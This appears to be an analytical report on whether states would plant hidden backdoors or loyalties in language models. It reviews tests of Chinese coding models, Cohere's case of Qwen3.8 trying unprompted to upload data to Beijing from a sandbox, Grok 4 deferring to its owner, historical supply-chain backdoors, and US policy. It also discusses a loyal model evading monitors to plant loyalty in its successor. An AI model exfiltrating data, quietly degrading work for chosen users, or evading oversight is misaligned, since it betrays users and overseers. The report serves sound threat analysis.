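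One example comes closer. Three of the developers let users see their models' reasoning. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, considered refusing and then wrote the code anyway. The code had more faults than usual, including six references to software components that didn't exist. Booz Allen interprets this and similar cases as models complying politely while making the code worse without saying so. But the reasoning it quotes contains no plan to write bad code, and conflicting instructions could have made the code worse without one.

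Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The first statement means only that the testers found no secret entrances in the code the models wrote. A model with a backdoor in its own weights could still respond to a trigger by writing ordinary-looking flaws, as the coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario does.

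The firm recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models it tested from government systems and critical infrastructure. The firm works for American defence and security agencies, ran the study on its own test platform, and says it has invested in tools to evaluate foreign models. A policy requiring such evaluations would probably bring it business.

### How much of the Hirundo result could be chance?

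Hirundo, a company that sells a method of removing unwanted behaviour from models, ran a more demanding test on Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. It repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only a phrase about the customer. Hirundo then attacked each working application with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as hackable if at least one succeeded. This is better evidence than a scanner's list of possible flaws.

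Luria reports three gaps:

- Applications for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one.
- Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed every user's secrets to anyone who logged in 28% more often.
- When the prompt also asked for secure code, applications for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

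The 19% is a relative increase. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), published on a Japanese security news site, gives the underlying rates as 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one. These fit Hirundo's ratio, since 70 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.19.

Hirundo built 190 applications for each contractor, so the gap is 11 percentage points and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

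√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 point to about 21, so the true difference could be anything from negligible to large. If the customer's nationality made no difference, a gap at least as big as the observed one would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time.

The gap between the contractors would meet the usual 5% threshold if Hirundo had made only this comparison. With three independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would meet the threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 1.7%, and the gap doesn't meet that. The design also allowed more than three comparisons. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and two measures of security make 12 possible comparisons, before counting any that involve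 the security instruction. If all 12 were independent, the chance that at least one would meet the 5% threshold by luck would be about 46%. They overlap, so the real figure is somewhat lower, but a company that chose which gaps to report after seeing the data could easily have found one that met the threshold by luck.

The comparison with the security instruction used even fewer applications, 70 for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. Hirundo also tested every application that ran, whereas BaxBench's own ranking counts only those that pass a full functional check. Luria explains that the stricter rule would have excluded most of what this small model writes. A competent developer might therefore have rejected some of the hackable applications before using them.

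Hirundo also altered the model's weights to remove what it calls Communist Party alignment, and reports that all three gaps then disappeared. This may not show that political training caused the gaps, because gaps picked for being the largest in a set of noisy measurements tend to shrink when measured again, even if the model has not changed. A fairer test would retrain a second copy of the model on unrelated material and see whether its gaps shrank too.

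Luria says the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, which rules out interference by Alibaba's servers. But all of a model's responses depend on its weights, including harmless ones, so locating the behaviour there doesn't show who caused it or why. Hirundo also sells the treatment that it says closed the gaps, so it clearly benefits if people believe that the problem exists and that the treatment works.

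### Deliberate design, censorship or ordinary variation

Three explanations could account for these findings. Someone may have trained the models to write weak code for particular customers. Training that makes a model avoid topics banned in China may also have damaged its work on requests that touch on them. Or the models may simply be sensitive to wording, as language models generally are, so that many changes to a prompt would raise or lower the quality of the code. The explanations lead to different predictions:

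| | Deliberate design | Side effect of censorship | Ordinary sensitivity to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which customers get weaker code** | Those worth spying on | Those connected with banned topics, even if they have no intelligence value | No consistent group |
| **Kind of flaw** | Flaws that the attacker can find and use | Varied, often with refusals or signs of conflict in the reasoning | Varied |
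| **Models from other countries** | Little or no effect, unless someone also tampered with them | Similar effects around whatever topics their developers restrict | Similar effects |
| **After removing the political training** | The effect could remain | The effect shrinks or disappears | The effect changes unpredictably |
| **When someone repeats the test** | The effect returns | The effect returns | The largest gaps shrink |

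CrowdStrike's result fits the censorship explanation best. Tibet and the Uyghurs are politically sensitive subjects in China, and a Uyghur community centre is a less obvious target for an operation against foreign software than a bank or an arms manufacturer. The model reasoning that Booz Allen collected also refers directly to Chinese restrictions. In one case, DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to write code for a Falun Gong organisation because China bans the group.

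Censorship training explains Booz Allen's results less well. A US federal agency isn't a banned topic, so censorship would have to affect the code less directly. Kimi K2.5 also refused sensitive requests and cited Chinese law, yet its code got no worse for the US agency. If censorship training degraded code in general, Kimi should have shown some effect. Its developer may have trained it differently, but that is an extra assumption.

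Ordinary sensitivity to prompts explains the modest changes in DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude without assuming anything about politics. It could also explain much of Hirundo's result. It explains Qwen3-Coder's results less well, because two firms found differences in the same direction. Their results only partly confirm each other, though, because the firms used different measures and comparisons, and firms that sell security have less reason to publish a test that finds nothing. None of the three repeated another's experiment exactly.

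Deliberate design has the weakest support. Hirundo's figures would mean that the model gave hackable applications to 59% of Chinese defence contractors, so a Chinese agency behind the scheme would have left its own country's contractors badly exposed. Nobody has reported a consistent flaw that one attacker could recognise and others would miss. A careful attacker might accept some of these drawbacks to have a plausible excuse, but then an assessor would need evidence beyond test results to tell a plot from an accident.

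A better experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers with no product to sell could choose one comparison in advance, build several thousand applications, include American, Chinese, French and Indian government customers, and run the same prompts on models from several countries. If only the Chinese models wrote weaker code for the American customer, and the flaws had a recognisable pattern, deliberate design would become much more plausible.

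### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

The most widely reported case began with a single test, in which a new Alibaba model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The Canadian AI company Cohere described the case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that people had downloaded the model more than three million times since its release in August.

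*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while Cohere was running Qwen3.8 through a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. Cohere had asked the model for a rule to detect malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an address on Alibaba Cloud. The attempt failed because Cohere had cut the test environment off from the internet. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

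Cohere estimated that such calls occurred fewer than once in 100,000. A buyer who tried 1,000 prompts would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a service handling 10 million steps a week could see up to 100. A model can therefore pass a reasonable test and still do something alarming in use.

Qwen tried to send data to Beijing during a security test, but there is little evidence beyond the behaviour itself. Cohere found no trigger, and the model sent only a test string, not confidential information. Cohere says it can't tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the destination address didn't exist. A spy would normally set up a working address first. An unclaimed address is still dangerous, because somebody else could register it and collect whatever other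 copies of the model send there.

The behaviour could plausibly be an accident of training. Developers train agents by having them practise in thousands of simulated computer environments and rewarding them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's practice environments regularly saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default, as Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's own models had developed odd habits in training and tried creative ways to get out of their test environments.

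Cohere looked for a cause by giving the model the beginning of its own network command and collecting hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers obtain temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. These percentages aren't comparable with the figure of one in 100,000, because they measure how the model completes a command it has been given. Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour, and a model given half a network command will naturally supply an address.

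Another security company, Check Point, replayed the moment of the upload 64 times to see whether the destination was fixed (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied. This is evidence against a simple backdoor built to send data to one server, and is consistent with a general tendency to upload things.

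Sixty-four replays can't rule out a rare behaviour. If the model chose a particular secret address 2% of the time, there would still be a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁴) of not seeing it in 64 attempts. The replays also started just before the upload, so they don't show what led the model to that point.

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells private installations of its own models to the kind of customer the incident would frighten. Check Point sells security products for AI agents. Only Alibaba can say what its training environments contained. It had not answered questions from two news outlets by 27 October, according to Cornelißen, but one day's silence is not evidence of anything.

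### DeepSeek's open bias and Grok 4's searches

A US government body has tested Chinese models more broadly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

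The first two results describe weak security that any attacker can exploit and that gives China no special advantage. They don't suggest a backdoor, because the weakness has no secret trigger. A model from a company that spends less on safety training would produce the same figures.

For the political bias, a state's role is documented. Booz Allen notes that Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values". The government intends this behaviour, but the requirement is public and the result is open bias, the mildest grade of subversion. This shows that the Chinese government can shape how its developers' models behave, which is evidence of opportunity but not of a hidden operation. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so its choice of what to test and publicise isn't neutral either.

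An American model, Grok 4, behaved in a way that looked more like loyalty to a person. In July 2025 users noticed that the model, made by Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found nothing in the model's written instructions that called for it. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and, because it identified itself as an xAI product, looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions.

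Nobody has shown that xAI intended this, and users could see the searches on their screens, so it doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty. The behaviour came partly from the weights, which led the model to treat its owner's opinion as relevant, and partly from the search tool and instructions around it. The episode is useful mainly as a warning that a model can consistently and recognisably favour a particular person without anyone having planted the preference, so favouritism towards a government wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it.

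### China's warning about Claude Code

China made its own accusation in July 2026, when the National Vulnerability Database, run by its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the ministry found that several versions released between April and June sent sensitive information to remote servers without users' consent. The ministry advised organisations to uninstall or upgrade the tool.

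The editorial also quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic "quietly deployed software to spy on China-based customers" in March. A developer had taken the tool's code apart and found a function that sent back signs of a user's location and identity. According to the editorial, the function was hidden with obfuscated code and steganography, which conceals one piece of information inside another. A member of the Claude Code team said on social media that it was an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output.

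This explanation is an admission that the function was deliberate, which nobody has conceded in any of the other cases. Its purpose is still disputed. Global Times calls the explanation unconvincing and asks why a company that only wanted to stop abuse would hide what it was doing. The question is fair, but Anthropic has enough commercial reason to catch competitors and protect its models without a government's encouragement. The editorial offers no evidence that an American agency ordered the tracking or received the data.

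The editorial presents the incident as a reason for China to rely on its own technology. It also recommends Chinese open-weight models to other countries and says that Western politicians have never provided solid evidence for their accusations against those models. The published tests support that complaint as far as deliberate backdoors are concerned, but not the broader suggestion that concerns about data leaks and insecure code have no basis.

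The function was in the software that connects Claude to a user's computer, so it is not evidence about whether Claude's weights contain a hidden behaviour. This case is much clearer than the others because a developer could read the tool's code, see what it collected and find the condition that activated it. To be as certain about Qwen3-Coder's weights, an investigator would probably need Alibaba's training data or an account from someone who worked on the model.

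## Would a state choose this over its other means?

For most purposes in late 2026, a state would probably choose its other means over hiding malicious behaviour in a language model. Several states have secretly weakened technology that other countries relied on, and they usually faced few consequences when exposed. But an intelligence service can often get what it wants sooner, and with more control, by using a stolen password or an ordinary software flaw. A hidden behaviour makes most sense when a state already has someone inside a developer, or when its usual methods can't reach the target.

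### What states have done to other technology

Four operations give the best evidence of how states approach this kind of work. In each, the attacker tampered with a product that many customers trusted, rather than breaking into each customer's systems separately.

| Operation | Sponsor | Evidence for the sponsor | First known step to public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto AG** | United States and West Germany | Leaked CIA history that a Swiss parliamentary committee judged authentic | 1950 to 2020 |
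| **Dual_EC_DRBG** | United States | Officials' statements about who wrote it, and leaked documents about the intent | 2003 to 2013 |
| **SolarWinds** | Russia | Formal American and British attribution | 2019 to 2020 |
| **XZ Utils** | Unknown | None that identifies anyone | 2021 to 2024 |

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In January 1950 the American codebreaker William Friedman proposed to Boris Hagelin, who would soon found the company, that he sell other countries only machines whose messages American intelligence could read. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes the unwritten agreement that followed, and how the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in June 1970. More than 120 countries bought its machines, but the Soviet Union and China never did (Nehring, 2020, *How did US and Germany spy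 on world leaders?*). The agencies shared the profits from sales that reached 51 million Swiss francs in 1975.

Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for almost a year. The BND pulled out in 1993, but the CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists didn't publish the full story until 2020. By then, the exposure mostly hurt parties other than the two agencies. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee GPDel, describes how the Swiss government suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies. The committee thought the suspension had no legal or factual justification.

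Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, and the United States put it forward for an international standard in 2003. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2006. The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From a secret number s, it releases most of one coordinate of the point sQ, and it takes a coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can calculate

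d × sQ = s × dQ = sP,

so a single output reveals the next secret number and all the later ones. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, calculate that in one real product an attacker who knew d would have to try only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities. Without d, nobody has published a practical way to do it.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible backdoor in 2007, but NIST kept the standard because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator by 2013, when newspapers reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm the backdoor. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one product, and RSA partly disputed the report, according to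 *The strange story of “Extended Random”*. NIST dropped the generator in April 2014, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). The NSA's reputation was still damaged in 2018, when the security writer Cluley described other algorithms that the agency wanted to make a global standard as "simply not trusted".

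Intruders entered the network of the American software company SolarWinds in 2019 and hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, its network-management program. The company estimated that 18,000 customers were affected, according to the defence publisher Janes. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and reported that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack* notes that Russian officials had disputed earlier reports of their government's involvement.

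The United States expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff and imposed sanctions that the law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called a "modest expansion" of existing ones. Even these penalties were partly a response to Russian actions other than SolarWinds.

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept contributing for more than two years. CyberScoop reports that other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan gained the right to add code without anyone's approval. In early 2024, Jia Tan used that right to install a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of a very large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident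 while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* calls the attacker "likely state-sponsored", but BTW Media points out that the public record doesn't establish who Jia Tan was. The patience fits an intelligence service. It is weak evidence, though, because a small group could also afford two years of part-time programming. If a state was responsible, exposure cost it the work and a few false names.

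The exposures depended heavily on leaks and luck. Experts identified the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG by studying its design, but the generator stayed in use for years. A government looking at this record could reasonably expect a well-made operation to last and the penalty for exposure to be mild. But the record covers only exposed operations, so it can't show how often states attempt them or how many fail before doing harm.

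### Where the comparison with language models fails

These operations show that states will spend years compromising a supplier, but they are a poorer guide to whether a state would choose a language model, because a model gives the attacker much less control. The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor relied on a mathematical relationship that always held. The best backdoor in the pre-training experiment by Hu and colleagues worked only about half the time on a single try. On some requests it failed all 32 tries, and the attacker couldn't have known in advance which ones.

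That might be good enough for a coding agent, which writes thousands of programs and has to weaken only some of them, but it would be useless to a commander who needs an enemy drone to ignore a specific convoy on a given morning.

Activation is also harder to direct. The XZ backdoor waited for hidden commands from the attacker, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and the SolarWinds intruders could choose which victims to pursue. A model on an isolated government network can't receive such commands, so it has to rely on a trigger chosen months or years earlier. The attacker may never find out whether the trigger worked. If a compromised assistant weakened a ministry's briefs before a negotiation, the other government would see the position the ministry took but not the one it would have taken otherwise.

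Crypto AG could sell weak machines to one country and secure ones to another. The Swiss committee believes that the company never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect what they bought. A developer that publishes a model gives everyone the same weights, so the trigger has to separate the intended victims from everyone else, including the attacker's own citizens. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can avoid relying on a trigger for this by giving one customer a different version.

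The main attraction of a compromised model is its wide reach, but that reach also gives more people a chance to notice the hidden behaviour. Cohere, which noticed the attempted upload, was only one of Qwen's many users. A state that often activates a backdoor gains more from it but is also more likely to lose it.

An attacker would also have less time to plant and use hidden behaviour in a language model than in some other technologies. Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in the American standard for nearly eight years, while developers often replace a model within months. In the time Jia Tan spent earning the XZ maintainer's trust, an AI company might release several generations of models. This disadvantage is smaller because people keep using old open-weight models after newer ones appear, and flawed code stays in place after its owner has stopped using the model that wrote it.

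An attacker also has to consider who else could use the weakness. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes how the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned about the company's weak machines in 1993 and set out to read their traffic itself. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its network equipment with its own point Q. Unknown attackers replaced that point with theirs, which let them decrypt customers' connections. Security flaws written by a compromised model would have even less protection, because a rival state or a criminal who found one could exploit it immediately, without needing a secret number.

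### The case for expecting such operations

Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers, partly because of past sabotage such as Stuxnet. The four operations above are better evidence for that judgement than Stuxnet is, because their sponsors tampered with products that many unrelated customers used. They also show that more than one side is willing to do this. The United States and a European ally did it for decades, and the American government is confident that Russia did it too.

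Compromising one coding agent could save a state money by replacing many separate break-ins. Suppose the state spends $1 billion, RAND's upper limit for a top-priority operation, and has a 25% chance of success. Suppose also that an ordinary break-in against a single target costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. On these partly invented figures, the state spends an average of $4 billion per compromised agent and $20 million per successful break-in. The agent is the better investment only if it gives access to more than 200 targets that the state wants. An agent that writes software for a whole country could easily do so. If the chance of success were 5%, the state would need more than 1,000 such targets, and enough people or AI agents to exploit them.

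The SolarWinds operation suggests that exploitation was a real limit, at least in 2020. *White House blames Russian spy agency SVR for SolarWinds hack* (Bing, 2021) reports that the operation compromised nine federal agencies and hundreds of companies. That is probably at most about one in twenty of the 18,000 customers affected.

Tampering with a model looks more attractive to a state that already has covert insiders at a leading AI company, as some researchers expect several states to. A state would want such people anyway, to steal weights and techniques, so tampering might require little extra recruiting. But the state could lose the insider as a result. An intelligence service that has waited years for someone to reach the right team may prefer a steady supply of stolen research to one attempt at planting a behaviour.

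A hidden behaviour can also do things that a stolen password can't, such as change what an intelligence assessment concludes, even on an isolated network. Banerjee and Aarne think, for example, that North Korea would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in the US government's AI agents if it learned that the government uses them to speed up its administrative work.

Deniability is another attraction. A deliberate bug in an AI-written program looks like the bugs that models produce by accident, and the tests of Chinese coding models show how hard it is to tell the two apart. A state might therefore expect that nobody could prove who was responsible, even if somebody noticed the flaws.

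### The case against

A state has to weigh these attractions against the methods it already uses. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, once the operatives have broken into the AI company, they might already be able to copy its research or model weights, and perhaps read what customers send to the model. Planting a backdoor would give the company more chances to catch them, and they would have to wait for the next model and hope that the poisoning works.

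The operatives would gain a supply of security flaws in AI-written software, but models already produce such flaws without sabotage, as CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 showed. An intelligence service could search for those accidental flaws without infiltrating a developer or planting anything. Planted flaws would be easier to find because the attacker would know what to look for, but that advantage may not justify years of preparation.

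For most aims, then, a hidden behaviour would have to compete with something simpler:

| Aim | Usual means | What a hidden behaviour would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading a ministry's files** | Stolen passwords, software flaws or a recruited official | Little, unless the files are on an isolated network and the model has a way to send them out |
| **Getting into many companies** | Flaws in widely used software, or a compromised update | New flaws in each program the model writes |
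| **Changing a government's decisions** | Recruited officials and propaganda | Influence over what analysts read first, with no official to recruit |
| **Disabling a weapon in war** | Malware, jamming or sabotaged parts | A failure that testing might not reveal, but with uncertain timing |

The risk of attribution is harder to weigh. The mild response to SolarWinds suggests that diplomatic penalties and sanctions don't deter ordinary espionage much. But the United States was reacting mainly to spying and the potential for disruption. A government that had to rewrite years of its country's software, or that lost soldiers because its drones failed, would probably respond far more harshly. Deniability also lasts only while the evidence is ambiguous, and a defector or a leaked document could prove the state's involvement years later, as happened with Crypto AG.

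A state that uses its own developer risks the developer's business as well. The CIA could accept losing Crypto AG, which was no longer a market leader when it closed. A leading AI company may be worth far more to its government as an employer, an exporter and a supplier to the armed forces than as a cover for one operation. A scandal can also hurt companies that had no proven part in it, as the Swiss government's treatment of Crypto AG's successors shows. Foreign buyers might abandon every model from the developer's country.

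A government with a leading AI industry has the easiest route, because it can direct a developer to plant a hidden behaviour, but it also has the most sales and influence to lose if the behaviour is discovered. North Korea has no major AI exporter to ruin, but without one it would have to infiltrate a foreign company or poison public data.

The risk of losing sales is a weaker deterrent if buyers don't wait for proof. When governments exclude a supplier because of its nationality, as several did with Huawei, they take away business that the supplier's government would otherwise want to protect. A state whose models have already lost the customers it cares about has less reason to keep hidden malicious behaviour out of them, but it also has less to gain from adding it, since those customers no longer use the models. The deterrent works best on a country that still hopes to sell to its rivals,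 and it works only if exposure would reduce those sales.

### When would the balance shift?

Whether a state would choose this method depends partly on what models can do without supervision. According to one argument made in 2025, planting a secret loyalty in a model of that time, such as Claude Opus 4, would have gained the attacker nothing valuable, because the model would have been too weak to advance anyone's interests much and too clumsy to hide what it was doing. A sensible attacker would therefore wait for a model that could help to stage a coup, persuade people better than any human could, or plant the same loyalty in its successors.

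The last of these abilities would matter most to a state, because it would solve the problem of short-lived models. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an attacker has a 10% chance of being caught each time it plants a loyalty. Over five successive models, its chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a model could pass on its loyalty undetected, the attacker would need to plant it only once. According to the argument, such a model would need at least the skills of a junior software engineer and AI researcher, and would have to complete a research project by itself and get around the company's security checks.

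Part of this list is already true. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. They have the engineering skill and probably much of the research skill.

The ability to hide is less certain. In the test Graves describes, researchers could see from Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that it was considering how to avoid detection. A loyal model that tampered with its successor would have to evade that kind of monitoring, as well as the people and other AI systems that check its work. It would also have to plant a loyalty that survived the rest of the successor's training. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do all of this, so models have only part of the capability that an attacker was supposed to wait for.

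The argument was also too demanding for states. In it, a loyalty's value depended on whether a model could help someone seize great power, but intelligence services routinely work for much smaller gains. A coding agent can leave a few useful flaws in a defence contractor's software without planning a coup or training a successor. It only has to recognise its target and write code that people use without checking closely. A planted flaw is more likely to get through when an agent writes, tests and submits its own changes than when a programmer reads an assistant's suggestions before accepting them, as many still did in 2025.

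A lack of autonomy is no longer a good reason to expect states to avoid planting narrow backdoors in coding agents. The stronger reasons are that these backdoors are unreliable, the models are soon replaced, and other methods are cheaper. Waiting still looks sensible for broad loyalties, because a model that chooses when to act could expose the whole operation with one bad choice.

AI agents currently make familiar kinds of break-in faster and cheaper, which gives states less reason to try something new. That could change as quickly as the models do. If defenders used the same agents to find and repair most ordinary flaws, stolen access would be harder to get, and the most capable attackers could turn to the AI companies to compromise the agents that write and repair the software.

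A state that expects loyalties to become valuable in a few years has to recruit or place insiders now, since they need time to reach the teams that train models. It might also test its methods early. Even under the 2025 argument, an attacker who planted a loyalty in a weak model would learn whether the technique worked. The test would probably use a harmless payload, which a developer who found it could easily mistake for an accident of training.

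## How do governments weigh the threat in their planning?

Officials who choose AI systems can't wait for proof that a state has tampered with a model, because it might arrive only after the damage is done. In public, they have mostly planned around what a developer could do, or what its government could make it do. On these grounds, American lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, and an American appeals court has accepted similar reasoning against an American company. China's security minister has also described American models as a danger. None of these officials has published evidence of malicious behaviour hidden in a model's weights.

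### The House committees' report

The most detailed public version of the American case is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month inquiry. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the committees wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

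Tampering was only part of the inquiry. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), lists the inquiry's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, whether they were copied from American models, and how companies acquire them.

The committees found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download the weights without a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading public library of open models. In one independent ranking, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, an article about the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's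 *Two Loops* (2026), reports that cheaper Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two services that provide models.

Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, because a student who tries a model once and a company that serves millions of customers with it may each add one to the count. The three companies' answers are more informative. Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as low as $125,000. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

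The committees' fifth finding comes closest to addressing hidden behaviour. In its heading, they warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cite outside research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That research doesn't show that anyone intended the flaws, and the committees don't claim so in the heading. The warning is sound, since routine tests have missed backdoors that researchers planted. But routine tests would miss a backdoor in an American model just as easily, so the finding is a reason to examine all models better.

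Much of the fifth finding is about the danger of hackers misusing capable models that anyone can download, not about models with hidden malicious behaviour. The committees cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests it refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to South Korea, where, according to public reports, an attacker broke into several large banks in September and October with a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

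The report therefore combines several concerns that call for different responses:

| Concern | Would it remain if nobody had tampered with any model? | Would keeping Chinese models out of federal systems help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence on Chinese developers** | Yes | Yes, within government |
| **Copying of American models** | Yes | Hardly, since the developers would keep their other customers |
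| **Hackers using open-weight models** | Yes | No, since anyone could still download them |
| **User data reaching China** | Yes | Mostly for models that run on Chinese servers |
| **Behaviour that tests miss** | Partly, because accidents of training can cause it | Yes, unless a renamed copy gets through |

Political support for restrictions is a poor guide to how likely officials think a hidden backdoor is, because a lawmaker could support every restriction in the report and still think tampering is unlikely. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

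The strictest of the 12 recommendations would stop federal agencies and their contractors from using models developed in China for government work, with few exceptions. It would also keep these models out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. Others would help buyers trace which models a product contains, fund an American open-weight alternative and have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically.

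### The Huawei precedent

The chairmen base their main argument for acting before there is proof on an example from telecoms. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen say drones from the Chinese company DJI followed the same pattern, spreading among police forces, farmers and power companies before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

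In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that companies chasing lower costs "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues".

Unlike replacing Huawei's equipment, replacing a language model requires no work on phone masts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Models are harder to find than Huawei's equipment, however, because companies can adapt, rename and resell them. For example, a government that ordered every company to stop using Moonshot's models would have missed Cursor's customers until somebody worked out that Cursor's Composer 2 contained one.

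Britain's experience with Huawei is closer to the problem of testing. For years, a British evaluation centre examined Huawei's source code under government oversight. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering faults, which the National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute to Chinese state interference. In July 2020, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from chips it relied on, the government ordered carriers to stop buying its 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Officials doubted that they could vouch for the products Huawei would make without those chips. Britain thus excluded a supplier because it could no longer check its products well enough, even with access to source code. A buyer of an open-weight model has only the weights, which are much harder to interpret.

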